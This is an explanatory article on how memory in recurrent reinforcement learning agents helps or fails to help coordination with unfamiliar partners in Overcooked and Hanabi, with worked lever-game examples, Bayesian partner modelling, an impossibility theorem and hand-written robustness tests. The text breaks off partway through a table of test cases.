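# Recurrent reinforcement learning agents and unfamiliar partners in cooperative games: what memory contributes to robustness

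## Recurrent agents, cooperative games and unfamiliar partners

A recurrent reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error and keeps a running summary of its past observations. Researchers use cooperative games to study how such agents work with partners they did not train with. In principle, an agent can use its summary to infer what its current partner is like and adjust its play. Experiments can test whether trained agents do this in practice.

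A situation from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver, shows why memory might matter. One cook has stopped moving while a finished soup waits in the pot. The other cook, the agent, can leave the soup to its partner or fetch it itself. If the partner has only paused, going after the same soup wastes steps and may end in a collision. If the partner has left the keyboard, the soup goes undelivered while the agent waits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses this situation as a test because a single frame of the game looks the same in both cases. Standing still is a legal move that any cook may make for a step or two, so the agent needs the preceding steps to tell whether its partner has paused or left.

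### Learning from reward, with and without a memory

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and repeats the cycle. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. A neural network usually computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. One complete play of the game is an episode. In a fully cooperative game all players receive the same reward, so training aims at the highest expected total for the team,

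E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the shared reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Experimenters normally freeze the weights before testing. Anything the agent picks up about a partner during a test episode must therefore sit somewhere other than the weights.

A memoryless policy, also called a feedforward policy, has no such place. It maps the current observation straight to an action, and the same frame always produces the same choice or the same odds over choices. A recurrent policy adds a hidden state, a vector of numbers that the network updates at every step:

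hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step, and f is a function with trained weights. The agent then chooses its action based on hₜ. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) use this form for agents that play Overcooked in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. The hidden state normally resets when a new episode begins. Its size stays fixed during the episode, whereas a full record of past observations and actions would grow with every step.

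To handle the motionless cook, a hand-built hidden state could store the partner's last position and the number of steps since that position changed. Each new frame either adds one to the count or resets it to zero, and the policy takes over the partner's work once the count passes some threshold. In a trained network, nobody writes this counter by hand, and training produces something equivalent only if it raises the reward.

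Two common designs for f are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Both contain gates, which are learned functions that control how much old information survives each update. In one common way of writing the GRU,

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ,

the network computes a candidate state h̃ₜ and a gate zₜ from the new observation and the old hidden state, and the formula applies to each entry of the vector separately. Where the gate is close to 0 the old value stays almost untouched, and where it is close to 1 the candidate replaces it. An LSTM works on similar lines but keeps a second internal vector, with separate gates for erasing, writing and reading. Mon-Williams and colleagues used a GRU.

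### The rules of Overcooked and Hanabi

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted the commercial video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. The team earns 20 points for each delivery. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with the tile in front of it to pick something up, put it down or fill a pot. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 steps.

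The floor plan decides what kind of cooperation the game demands. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, which most later studies reuse:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to some of the work than to the rest.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel around a loop without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so that neither can complete a soup alone.
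- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

Standard Overcooked is fully observable. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes the agent's input as a stack of 26 grids that mark where both cooks stand, which way they face, where objects lie and what the pots contain. The grids show the current state of the kitchen but not the partner's policy. Since little else is hidden, the game is convenient for studying partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later version of the game with hidden information and a limited field of view.

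Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, is built around hidden information from the start. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the game as a research benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour contains three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

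- gives a hint, which names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in another player's hand, at the cost of one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

The maximum score is 25, one point for each card in the stacks. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but much of the research before 2019 credited such a team with the cards it had already played. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies score lost games the same way.

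Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Early in the game, a hint about a single red card usually means that the card is worth playing now, since a teammate would have little other reason to mention it.

Players also have to remember old hints, but in the standard research software each observation lists, by default, what earlier hints have revealed about every card. A Hanabi agent therefore does not need memory for literal card knowledge, but the default observation does not record how its partner has tended to behave.

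### Conventions, and the ways agents train

A convention is an arbitrary agreement that works only if both players follow it. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, in which one player hints "blue" to tell the other to play the leftmost card. A partner who doesn't know the convention would learn only which cards are blue.

Human players also rely on shared understandings of this sort. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the probability that each played card would fail if the player had used only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In 425 games from a public website, human players failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, which indicates that the choice of hint conveyed information beyond its literal content. The gap is probably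 near the high end for human play because the site's community publishes its own system of conventions. It also can't be attributed to conventions alone, since a partner who merely prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap.

Learned agents usually acquire their conventions through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or alongside a fixed companion. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the result with a game involving ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without consulting each other, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Under self-play, a pair settles on one of the nine and scores the full point every time.

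Cross-play tests an agent with partners from separate training runs. If each run settles at random on one of the nine identical levers, two agents from different runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would do far better with strangers by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play gives them no reason to choose it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn in separate runs to swerve left or right and crash half the time when they meet.

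If J(πᵢ, πⱼ) is the average team score with agent i in the first seat and agent j in the second, the cross-play score of the pair is

½ [ J(πᵢ, πⱼ) + J(πⱼ, πᵢ) ].

Averaging over the seats matters because the two positions in a kitchen can demand different work. Researchers subtract the cross-play score from the self-play score and treat a large gap as a sign that an agent coordinates poorly with unfamiliar partners. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with such partners without prior agreement or further training. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, distinguish between partners from different runs of the same training method and partners trained by different methods. Many scores conceal this distinction, but success with the first group does not guarantee success with the second.

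The difficulty is specific to games where players depend on each other. In chess, an opponent who departs from the best line usually makes the game easier to win. Carroll and colleagues contrast this with a small cooperative game in which the agent picks a branch worth 8 points, expecting its partner to make the choice that earns them. The partner makes the other choice, and both receive 1. In Overcooked, their self-play agents likewise scored well when paired with themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human players.

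Population training is meant to prevent this by giving one agent many partners, usually one drawn at random for each episode. An Overcooked agent might cook with a quick partner in one episode and a hesitant one in the next, without being told which it has. Knott and colleagues used recurrent networks so that the agent could work out its partner's "type" within an episode. (Population-based training is a different procedure that trains a group of agents together, drops the weakest and copies the strongest with altered settings.) Researchers also reserve some partners, called held-out partners, for testing only.

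### What it means for a partner to play differently

"Unfamiliar partner" covers several situations, and they make different demands on an agent.

A new partner may follow a different convention. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes two trained agents, Rank Bot and Color Bot. Rank Bot names a card's rank to signal that it is playable, and its partner will often play the card without knowing the colour. Color Bot, which earned a small extra reward for colour hints during training, communicates mostly through colours. Both play competently, but an agent used to one may misread the other, and the literal content of a hint does not show which convention is in use.

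Partners can also differ in skill or habits while sharing the agent's general approach to the game. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied how many steps their Overcooked partners had to wait between actions, separately for preparing ingredients and for serving soup. A partner might be quick with onions but slow with dishes, which changes the best division of labour. In a version of the game with both tomato and onion soup, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with a population of partners ignored the tomatoes and kept to its own plan, so the pair made mixed soups that matched no order. Population training prepares an agent only for the kinds of variety in the population, and although this agent's training partners had different conventions for making onion soup, apparently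 none had this preference for tomatoes.

Finally, the partner can change during an episode. A person may get tired, learn the game, or walk away, as in the case of the motionless cook. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested an abrupt change by replacing the partner halfway through a test episode with one whose strengths were reversed. After the switch, an agent that had correctly identified the first partner had a wrong estimate, backed by more evidence than it would have had at the start of the episode. It had to discard old information from its hidden state as well as add new information.

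### Memory that has nothing to do with the partner

A recurrent network also retains facts about the game itself. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of Battleship with no partner, in which the agent observes only whether its last shot hit, so it must remember where it has already fired.

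The two uses of memory are harder to separate in a cooperative game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook can see the recipe. The other has to infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries to the pot. An agent that remembers those ingredients learns the recipe from its partner's behaviour, but it may not learn whether this partner is slow, stubborn or about to leave.

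Better scores also do not show that a recurrent agent benefits from remembering past observations. Tao and colleagues compared agents on simulated walking robots, and in some tasks a recurrent agent that saw only positions outperformed a memoryless agent that saw the full state. The memoryless agent already had all the information, so the recurrent agent's advantage must have come from something other than memory, such as the way its network learns.

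Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) found in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that agents can succeed at predicting one another without using their memory much. In their test, four agents trained together, and the team earned reward when each correctly predicted the others' next actions. Recurrent agents scored 9.97 on average. Recurrent agents that received no observations still scored 8.94, because the group had settled on simple, synchronised behaviour that they could predict without observing one another. When the experimenters replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules, the score of the recurrent agents with observations fell to 4.80. The same type of network did better when it trained from scratch beside partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. These agents could not rely on a prior convention to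 know where in the cycle a partner was, and their actions came to depend much more on the hidden state.

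## Why memory should help an agent adapt to its partner

In a cooperative cooking game, an agent's partner is part of its environment and follows a rule the agent cannot see. Reinforcement learning has a standard treatment for problems with a fixed hidden feature. Applied to partners, this treatment specifies what the agent's memory should contain and which assumptions must hold for memory to help.

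### The partner as a hidden part of the game

In state s of the game, the agent takes action a and the partner takes action u. A partner with a fixed policy π_z chooses u with probability π_z(u | s), where z is the partner's type, meaning its skill, habits or conventions. The next state depends on both actions. The agent can treat the partner's random choice as part of the game's rules, much as a backgammon player treats the dice. If the agent knew z, it would face a single-player problem in which the current state contains everything relevant to the best action, so a memoryless policy could be optimal.

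Each episode pairs the agent with a partner whose type z comes from some distribution p(z) and stays the same until the episode ends. The pair (s, z) still determines the probabilities of everything that follows, but the agent observes only s, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Knott and colleagues model human-AI collaboration this way, with the other players' policies as the hidden variable. Standard Overcooked is partially observable in this sense even though the agent sees the whole kitchen.

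Past observations matter in a POMDP because they carry information about the hidden part. The agent can summarise that information in a belief bₜ(z), the probability of each type given everything observed up to step t. The belief starts at p(z), and Bayes' rule updates it after each action by the partner:

bₜ₊₁(z) = bₜ(z) π_z(uₜ | sₜ) / Σ_z′ bₜ(z′) π_z′(uₜ | sₜ).

The formula shifts probability toward the types that made the observed action likely. It leaves out the agent's own action, which is no evidence about z because the agent chose it without knowing z. When the agent sees only the next state and not the partner's action, it must add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led there. For example, a cook who has not moved may have chosen to wait, or may have pushed against a counter it was already facing.

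The belief is all that the agent needs to remember about its partner. If two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, with the same time left, they call for the same action. The value V(s, b) of being in state s with belief b therefore satisfies

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σ_z b(z) Σᵤ π_z(u | s) [ r + γ V(s′, b′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state (averaged over, if chance plays a part) and b′ is the updated belief. Because b′ appears on the right-hand side, an action can be worth taking for what it will reveal.

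*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes an agent of this kind. "Ad hoc" coordination means working with others without any prior agreement. A designer gives the agent a list of hypothetical types, each a complete rule of behaviour. The agent computes its belief over the list and takes the action with the highest expected long-term payoff. Its planner simplifies the equation above by holding the belief fixed while it looks ahead. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) dates the method to 2013.

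Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that such an agent eventually plays optimally if the other players keep their types, learn deterministically (if they learn at all), and follow behaviours on the list. The proof uses a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which shows that predictions eventually become correct if the starting belief does not exclude the truth. This may take longer than a game of Overcooked, which ends after 400 steps. It is also a strong assumption that the list includes the other players' behaviours. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) generated its types automatically instead of having an expert write them, but it still assumed that the true type was among them.

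A list of hypothesised partner types can be useful even when it is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested their agent in a foraging game, where players collect items on a grid and some items take several players to lift. None of the types on the agent's list exactly matched the other players, but the agent still earned more than twice as much per time step as three learning algorithms that had no such list.

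### From Bayes' rule to a trained network

A recurrent network gets no list of types and no formula. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained theirs only to maximise

E_{z∼p(z)} E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

the expected total reward over partners drawn from p(z). The type affects the reward, but it is never an input to the network.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training for average reward favours Bayesian behaviour. They study networks that train on many tasks drawn from a distribution and then adapt to each task through their memory, with the weights fixed. A partner type can be treated as a task. Among training episodes that begin the same way, each partner type appears in proportion to its probability given that opening, as calculated by Bayes' rule. The average reward for an action after that opening is therefore already weighted by the correct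 belief about the partner. Training that raises average reward pushes the policy towards the action a Bayesian agent would take, and the network needs a hidden state that distinguishes between openings whenever their best actions differ.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for the chance of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate depends only on the two counts, so heads then tails should lead to the same memory state as tails then heads. The researchers trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its hidden states, which formed nearly the grid that the theory predicts.

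Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all with known optimal solutions. In the bandit tasks, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on 20-step episodes, LSTM agents behaved almost identically to optimal agents.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayes-optimal agent. They could usually map a network's state to a state of the optimal agent that led to the same output, but the reverse mapping sometimes failed. They suspect that the networks kept details the task did not require, such as the order of the tosses. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped well onto those of the optimal agent, probably because a large random network tends to produce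 a different state for each history. A hidden state can therefore contain information about the past even without training.

None of these tasks included a partner, and all were small enough for the optimal solution to be known. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. For a game the size of Overcooked, the theory gives a reason to expect that an agent will form something like a belief about the hidden state, but does not guarantee it.

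### A worked example with two levers

In an illustrative game, two players sit at separate consoles for 10 rounds. In each round, the partner pulls lever A or lever B, and the agent either pulls a lever too or presses a safe button. If the agent pulls a lever, the team scores 1 point if the two levers match and 0 if they differ. The button always scores 0.6. Half of all partners always pull A, and half always pull B. After each round, a display shows the partner's move, even if the agent pressed the button, and then goes blank before the next choice. An agent without memory therefore sees the same thing before every choice.

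A memoryless policy must choose each action with the same probability in every round. Any mixture of A and B matches the partner half the time on average and earns 0.5 a round, so its best option is to press the safe button in all ten rounds and earn 6.0. An agent with memory can press the button once, see which lever the partner pulls, and match it for the remaining nine rounds. It earns 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, and its hidden state only has to store which lever the partner pulled.

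Here the agent learns the partner's type without giving up any payoff. If the display worked only when the agent pulled a lever itself, the agent would learn nothing by pressing the safe button. An agent that considered only the next payoff would press the button ten times, and so would a planner that looked ahead but held its belief fixed. The best policy would be to guess a lever in the first round, which lowers that round's expected payoff by 0.1 but brings the expected total to 9.5.

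In the original game, more than one policy earns 9.6. One copies the partner's last pull. Another keeps pulling the lever the partner pulled in round 1, regardless of what the partner does later. Both press the safe button first and behave identically with a constant partner, so training with constant partners gives no reason to prefer either. Their scores differ when a partner does something new.

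| Partner | Always safe | Copy last move | Lock on after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lever throughout | 6.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Switches levers after round 5 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Alternates every round | 6.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

When the partner switches after round 5, the copying policy misses once and recovers. The policy that locked on misses five times in a row and finishes below the memoryless policy. With an alternating partner, the copying policy is always one round behind, so its only return is the 0.6 from the first round. Memory raises the return with partners the agent was trained to expect, but it can lower the return with other partners, sometimes to almost nothing.

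Bayes' rule does not determine which of the two policies a network will learn. After one A, the belief puts probability 1 on "always A" and 0 on "always B". If a B then appears, the update divides zero by zero, because "always A" gives that move probability 0. Ortega and colleagues point out that when a network receives an observation in a memory state never paired with it in training, the result depends on how the network happens to generalise. Two networks with the same training score could therefore react to the switch in opposite ways.

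Training with a wider range of partners fixes this. Suppose the agent trains with four equally common types: always A, always B, alternating starting with A, and alternating starting with B. One observation no longer identifies the partner, so the best policy presses the safe button twice and then predicts every move. It scores 9.2 with all four types. Compared with copying, it scores 0.4 lower with constant partners and 8.6 higher with alternating ones.

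#### Partners that are only mostly consistent

Now suppose that each partner has a favourite lever but pulls it with probability 0.8 in each round, independently of earlier rounds. Both favourites are equally common. After a single A, the belief that the partner favours A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the predicted chance of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That is above 0.6, so pulling A beats the safe button. If the partner then pulls B, the evidence cancels, the prediction returns to 0.5 and the agent should go back to the button. In general only the difference between the two counts matters. The best policy pulls whichever lever the partner has used more often and plays safe when the counts are level.

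Over ten rounds this counting policy earns about 7.4 on average. Copying the last move earns about 6.7, and knowing the partner's favourite from the start would earn 8.0. The memoryless policy still earns 6.0, so noise has cut the advantage of memory from 3.6 to 1.4.

Counting is the best policy for a noisy partner whose favourite never changes, so it responds slowly to a partner whose favourite does change. If the partner pulls A five times and then B five times, A still has the higher count before each of the last five rounds, so the agent misses all five and earns 4.6.

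Albrecht and Ramamoorthy dealt with a stricter form of this problem. In the ordinary update, a type that has once received probability zero stays at zero, even if the partner later adopts that behaviour. They replaced the product of past action probabilities with a weighted sum in which recent actions count for more. In a two-player foraging test where the partner changed its behaviour every 10 to 20 steps, the modified agent did as well as a version that was always given the true type. It also beat the ordinary update, including a version that used only the nine most recent events. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy chose the weights by hand, whereas a recurrent network has to learn from its training partners how quickly to forget, and it gets no reward for forgetting if those partners never change.

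### Robustness with and without memory

An agent can be robust to different partners in two ways. Memory-free robustness means doing well with varied partners when the current observation is enough to determine a good action. Memory-dependent robustness means doing well when the right action depends on the partner's type, which the agent can infer only from past behaviour.

The payoff of the safe button determines which of the two the lever game requires. If that payoff is c, with c between 0.5 and 1, the best memoryless policy earns 10c and the best policy with memory earns c + 9 with constant partners. The advantage of memory is therefore 9(1 − c), which is 3.6 at c = 0.6. At c = 1 the advantage disappears, even though the partners are just as varied, because pressing the button is then a best response to every partner and the agent gains nothing from knowing which one it has.

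In a kitchen, a cook blocking a partner who is carrying soup should step aside almost regardless of who the partner is, and the problem is visible in the current frame. But the cook needs memory to judge whether a motionless partner has paused or left the keyboard, because both look the same in a single frame. The three categories of Knott and colleagues' hand-written tests reflect this distinction between situations that need memory and those that don't.

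An average score over many partners mixes the two abilities. The always-safe policy earns 6.0 in every row of the table above without adapting to any partner. An agent that trains with many partners may likewise learn a cautious compromise that works tolerably with all of them.

Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019), in *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give figures for such a compromise in a small driving simulation. The agent follows another vehicle on a two-lane road. It loses 1 point for each time step and 30 for a crash. The other driver may be fast or slow, and may keep to its lane or change lanes erratically. The researchers compared three hand-written policies:

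- a greedy policy, which always tries to overtake, scored −227.5 with a random mixture of drivers;
- a conservative policy, which stays behind, scored −71.1;
- an adaptive policy, which estimates the driver's type from its past moves and then chooses between the other two, scored −57.3.

The adaptive policy gave the best result, but about 156 of the 170 points by which it beat the greedy policy came from switching to a better fixed policy. Someone who compared the adaptive agent only with the greedy one would have attributed all 170 points to memory.

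#### Traces in the game world

Past behaviour can also leave marks that a memoryless agent can see. If the levers in the constructed game stayed down after each pull, the agent could see its partner's last move when choosing its own. A memoryless policy could copy that move and earn 9.6 with constant partners. With noisy partners it would earn about 6.7, less than the 7.4 from counting, because the levers show only the last move. In Overcooked, a single frame with several finished soups left on a counter suggests that the partner cooks but does not deliver.

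An agent can even leave such marks for itself. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent on a line has to reach one of four targets but does not know which. A teammate identifies the target with a sequence of two signals, each either A or B. The agent has no memory, so it moves to position 4 after an A and position 5 after a B, then works out the first signal from where it is standing. It reaches the target in three steps, as fast as an agent with a memory could. Zhou and colleagues call this state-based bookkeeping and suggest adding randomness to the agent's movements to prevent it. Such bookkeeping complicates any comparison between recurrent and memoryless agents, since a memoryless agent that does well with varied partners may be storing information in the kitchen.

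### When memory can be expected to help

The argument so far depends on several conditions, and memory can fail to help if any one of them is missing.

Inferring a partner's type helps only if different types call for different responses. In the driving simulation, all three policies scored −29.0 behind a fast driver who kept to its lane, so inference offered no benefit with that driver. A difference between partners may also be useless to an agent that cannot act on it. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents' hidden states held less information about their partners when the agents could not influence which task the partner worked on.

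The partner's behaviour must also reveal its type. If each lever-puller chose its favourite with probability 0.5, the agent could not tell the two types apart however long it watched. It also cannot distinguish partners who differ only in situations that have not yet come up. For example, it cannot learn how its partner handles a blocked corridor until a corridor is blocked, and in a game like Overcooked the agent's own choices partly determine whether that happens.

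Memory helps only if enough of the episode remains for the agent to use what it has learned. In a lever game, memory doesn't help if there is only one round, but over two rounds the best policy earns 1.6, compared with 1.2 without memory. The agent needs more time when its partners are noisy. If they keep to their lever 80 percent of the time, the agent earns only 1.28 over two rounds. Overcooked gives an agent hundreds of steps to watch its partner, while each player makes far fewer moves in a game of Hanabi.

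Training must include varied partners, with enough of each type. An agent trained only with partners who always pull A would score a perfect 10 by always pulling A. It would get no reward for attending to its partner, and would score zero with a partner who always pulls B. A lopsided population rewards memory only slightly. If 95 percent of partners pull A, the memoryless policy "always A" averages 9.5 and the best policy with memory averages 9.95. The advantage of memory falls from 3.6 points to 0.45, although the two types are as different as before. Training maximises an average, and Ortega and colleagues warn that strategies trained this way are insensitive to risk and can be brittle when the training distribution is wrong.

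Finally, optimisation has to find the solution. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the best policy the objective allows. The network needs enough memory to distinguish histories that require different actions, and in the worst case the number of such histories grows exponentially with episode length. Learning to act is harder than learning to predict, because the optimal actions are not available as examples and the network has to improve its policy while it learns what to remember. For example, early in training in the kitchen, an agent that cannot yet cook soup gains little from knowing how quickly its partner serves it. By the time it can cook, it may have settled into a routine that ignores the partner.

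A low score with unfamiliar partners could result from a failure of any of these conditions, so a low score alone does not show that the network was unable to remember.

### Partners that react to the agent

The partners considered so far ignore the agent's earlier actions, but people and learning programs respond to them. The hidden-type formulation can partly accommodate such partners. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy define a type as a program that may take the whole history of play as its input, so a partner who learns is just another type. The belief update keeps the same form, with the history replacing the current state. But the agent's actions now affect the partner's later behaviour, so an early experiment can have lasting effects.

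Two players who both adapt can also fail to coordinate, even if each one's rule is sensible. In another constructed case, both players in the lever game copy each other's last move and open with different levers. They swap levers in every round and never match. An agent with no memory that pulled A every time would match a partner that copies from round 2 onwards and earn at least 9.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether some learning rule could succeed with every adaptive partner. In their setting Alice, the learner, and Bob, her partner, play the same simple game over and over without end. Alice knows the table of payoffs but not Bob's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened. They measure her result by her regret:

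regret = maxₑ V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

Here φ is Bob's strategy, π is Alice's, V is her long-run average payoff, and e ranges over the fixed actions she could have repeated from the start. The first term accounts for how Bob would have reacted to that repetition. A learning rule succeeds if Alice's regret is never above zero, whatever strategy Bob follows.

A simple example shows that no rule for choosing actions can do as well as possible with every partner. One version of Bob cooperates for a payoff of 2 as long as Alice always plays her first action. If she ever plays the second, he switches permanently to an action that pays 1. Another version of Bob does the same with Alice's two actions exchanged. Alice cannot tell which Bob she has before she moves, and a wrong first move limits her to 1 from then on. The best she can do for both is to pick an action by coin toss and keep playing it, which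 earns an average of 1.5, compared with 2 for the right action.

One might object that such an unforgiving partner is unrealistic in a cooperative game. Loftin and Oliehoek accept this and restrict Bob to strategies they call open-ended. Whatever Alice has done in the past, if she commits to an action from now on, her long-run average approaches a value that depends only on that action. Bob therefore forgives every mistake in the end. Their main theorem is that success remains impossible. For any number of actions N of at least 3, there is a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which every learning rule meets some open-ended Bob who leaves it with a regret of at least

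½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. The bound is close to 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof uses a game with N actions in which both players get a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that Alice's rule eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then always plays the action she was least likely to settle on. Alice continues to score about 1/N on average, although she would score 1 by switching to Bob's action.

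Suppose instead that, under her rule, she never stops trying alternatives. Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action and plays at random for that long before starting to match her. She nearly always switches before he starts. If chance determines whether she settles on an action, Bob can defeat her rule by combining the two strategies.

The theorem covers any policy that conditions on history, including every recurrent network, however large its hidden state. It shows that no learning rule can come with a guarantee for all partners. But this is a worst-case result. Play goes on forever, and Bob's strategy is tailored to Alice's learning rule, although he cannot foresee her random choices and need not have any reason to behave as he does. Overcooked and Hanabi partners are not designed to frustrate one particular agent, and the theorem does not predict that agents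 will fail with them. It also does not rule out high average reward over a stated distribution of partners, which is the aim of population training. Some assumption about the partner is still unavoidable, and for a trained network it comes from the choice of training partners.

The result also has a gap when applied to real computers. If a learning rule decides at random whether to settle, the Bob in the proof may follow a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable, open-ended partner.

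Older guarantees assumed a limit on how long a partner takes to respond. If Alice knows how long she must try an action to get a fair estimate of its long-run value, she can test each action in turn. Loftin and Oliehoek show that this assumption fails even for fictitious play, a familiar learning method in which a player responds to the frequencies of all the partner's past actions. If Alice has pulled lever A for 100 rounds and then tries B, a partner using fictitious play does not follow until she has chosen B more often than A, which takes more than 100 further rounds. The time needed for a fair trial therefore grows with the number of rounds already played.

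Loftin and Oliehoek propose restricting why Bob adapts instead of how quickly he reacts. One version assumes that Bob adapts only if he expects adaptation to earn more than any simpler strategy would, given what he believes about Alice. Another limits how many levels deep he reasons. Players at the lowest level never adapt, players at the next level adapt to those players, and so on. Both assumptions would exclude partners whose behaviour makes sense only as a trap for one learning rule, while still allowing partners who learn. Loftin and Oliehoek leave it to future work to find learning rules with guarantees under either assumption.

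## Hand-written tests of partner behaviour in Overcooked

An agent's average score can hide the failures that matter most with unfamiliar partners. If one partner in 200 leaves the keyboard at the start of a game and the agent then delivers no soup, the average falls by half a percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. But if thousands of people play with the agent, many of them will encounter the failure. Knott and colleagues responded by borrowing the unit test from software engineering. In a unit test, a programmer specifies an unusual input and the correct output, then checks whether the program produces that output.

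They had considered testing agents with people, but in preliminary trials human play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything, and even a large user study would probably miss the rarest situations. They had also considered searching automatically for the partner that causes the worst result. In a cooperative game this search has a trivial answer, since a partner who stands in front of the serving counter guarantees a score of zero with any agent.

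Average reward is still the usual measure. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) evaluates Overcooked agents by how well they perform with ten held-out partners, which were trained with randomly altered rewards to make them play differently. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also reports average returns, both with other trained agents and with programs that stand in for people.

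### From a situation to a test

Knott and colleagues first listed situations in words, such as a soup that someone has cooked but not delivered, or a partner who has only just started to learn the game. They then turned each situation into a specific kitchen arrangement where the right move would be obvious to a person. The agent passes if it makes that move within a time limit. They also trained some agents, watched them play, played with them in deliberately odd ways, and wrote tests for the weaknesses they found.

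A learned agent may react to details that should not matter, such as which counter a dish is on. Each test therefore has several versions with slightly different starting positions. Knott and colleagues dropped any situation where the right move was debatable. For example, if one pot needs an onion and the partner's hands are empty, fetching either an onion or a dish could be right, depending on how the partner likes to play. If the partner is already holding a dish, the agent should fetch the onion.

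The tests fall into three categories. In a state robustness test, the right move would be roughly the same with any partner, and the difficulty comes from an unusual kitchen. In an agent robustness test, the right move depends on what the partner is doing, but the agent can choose it without knowing the partner's past behaviour. The last category, agent robustness with memory, is for cases where Knott and colleagues judged that the agent needs the history to identify its partner. The full suite has ten kinds of test:

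| Category | Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent is in an unlikely place | Keep playing as normal |
| State | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Keep playing as normal |
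| Agent | The partner blocks a dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Agent | Both cooks hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
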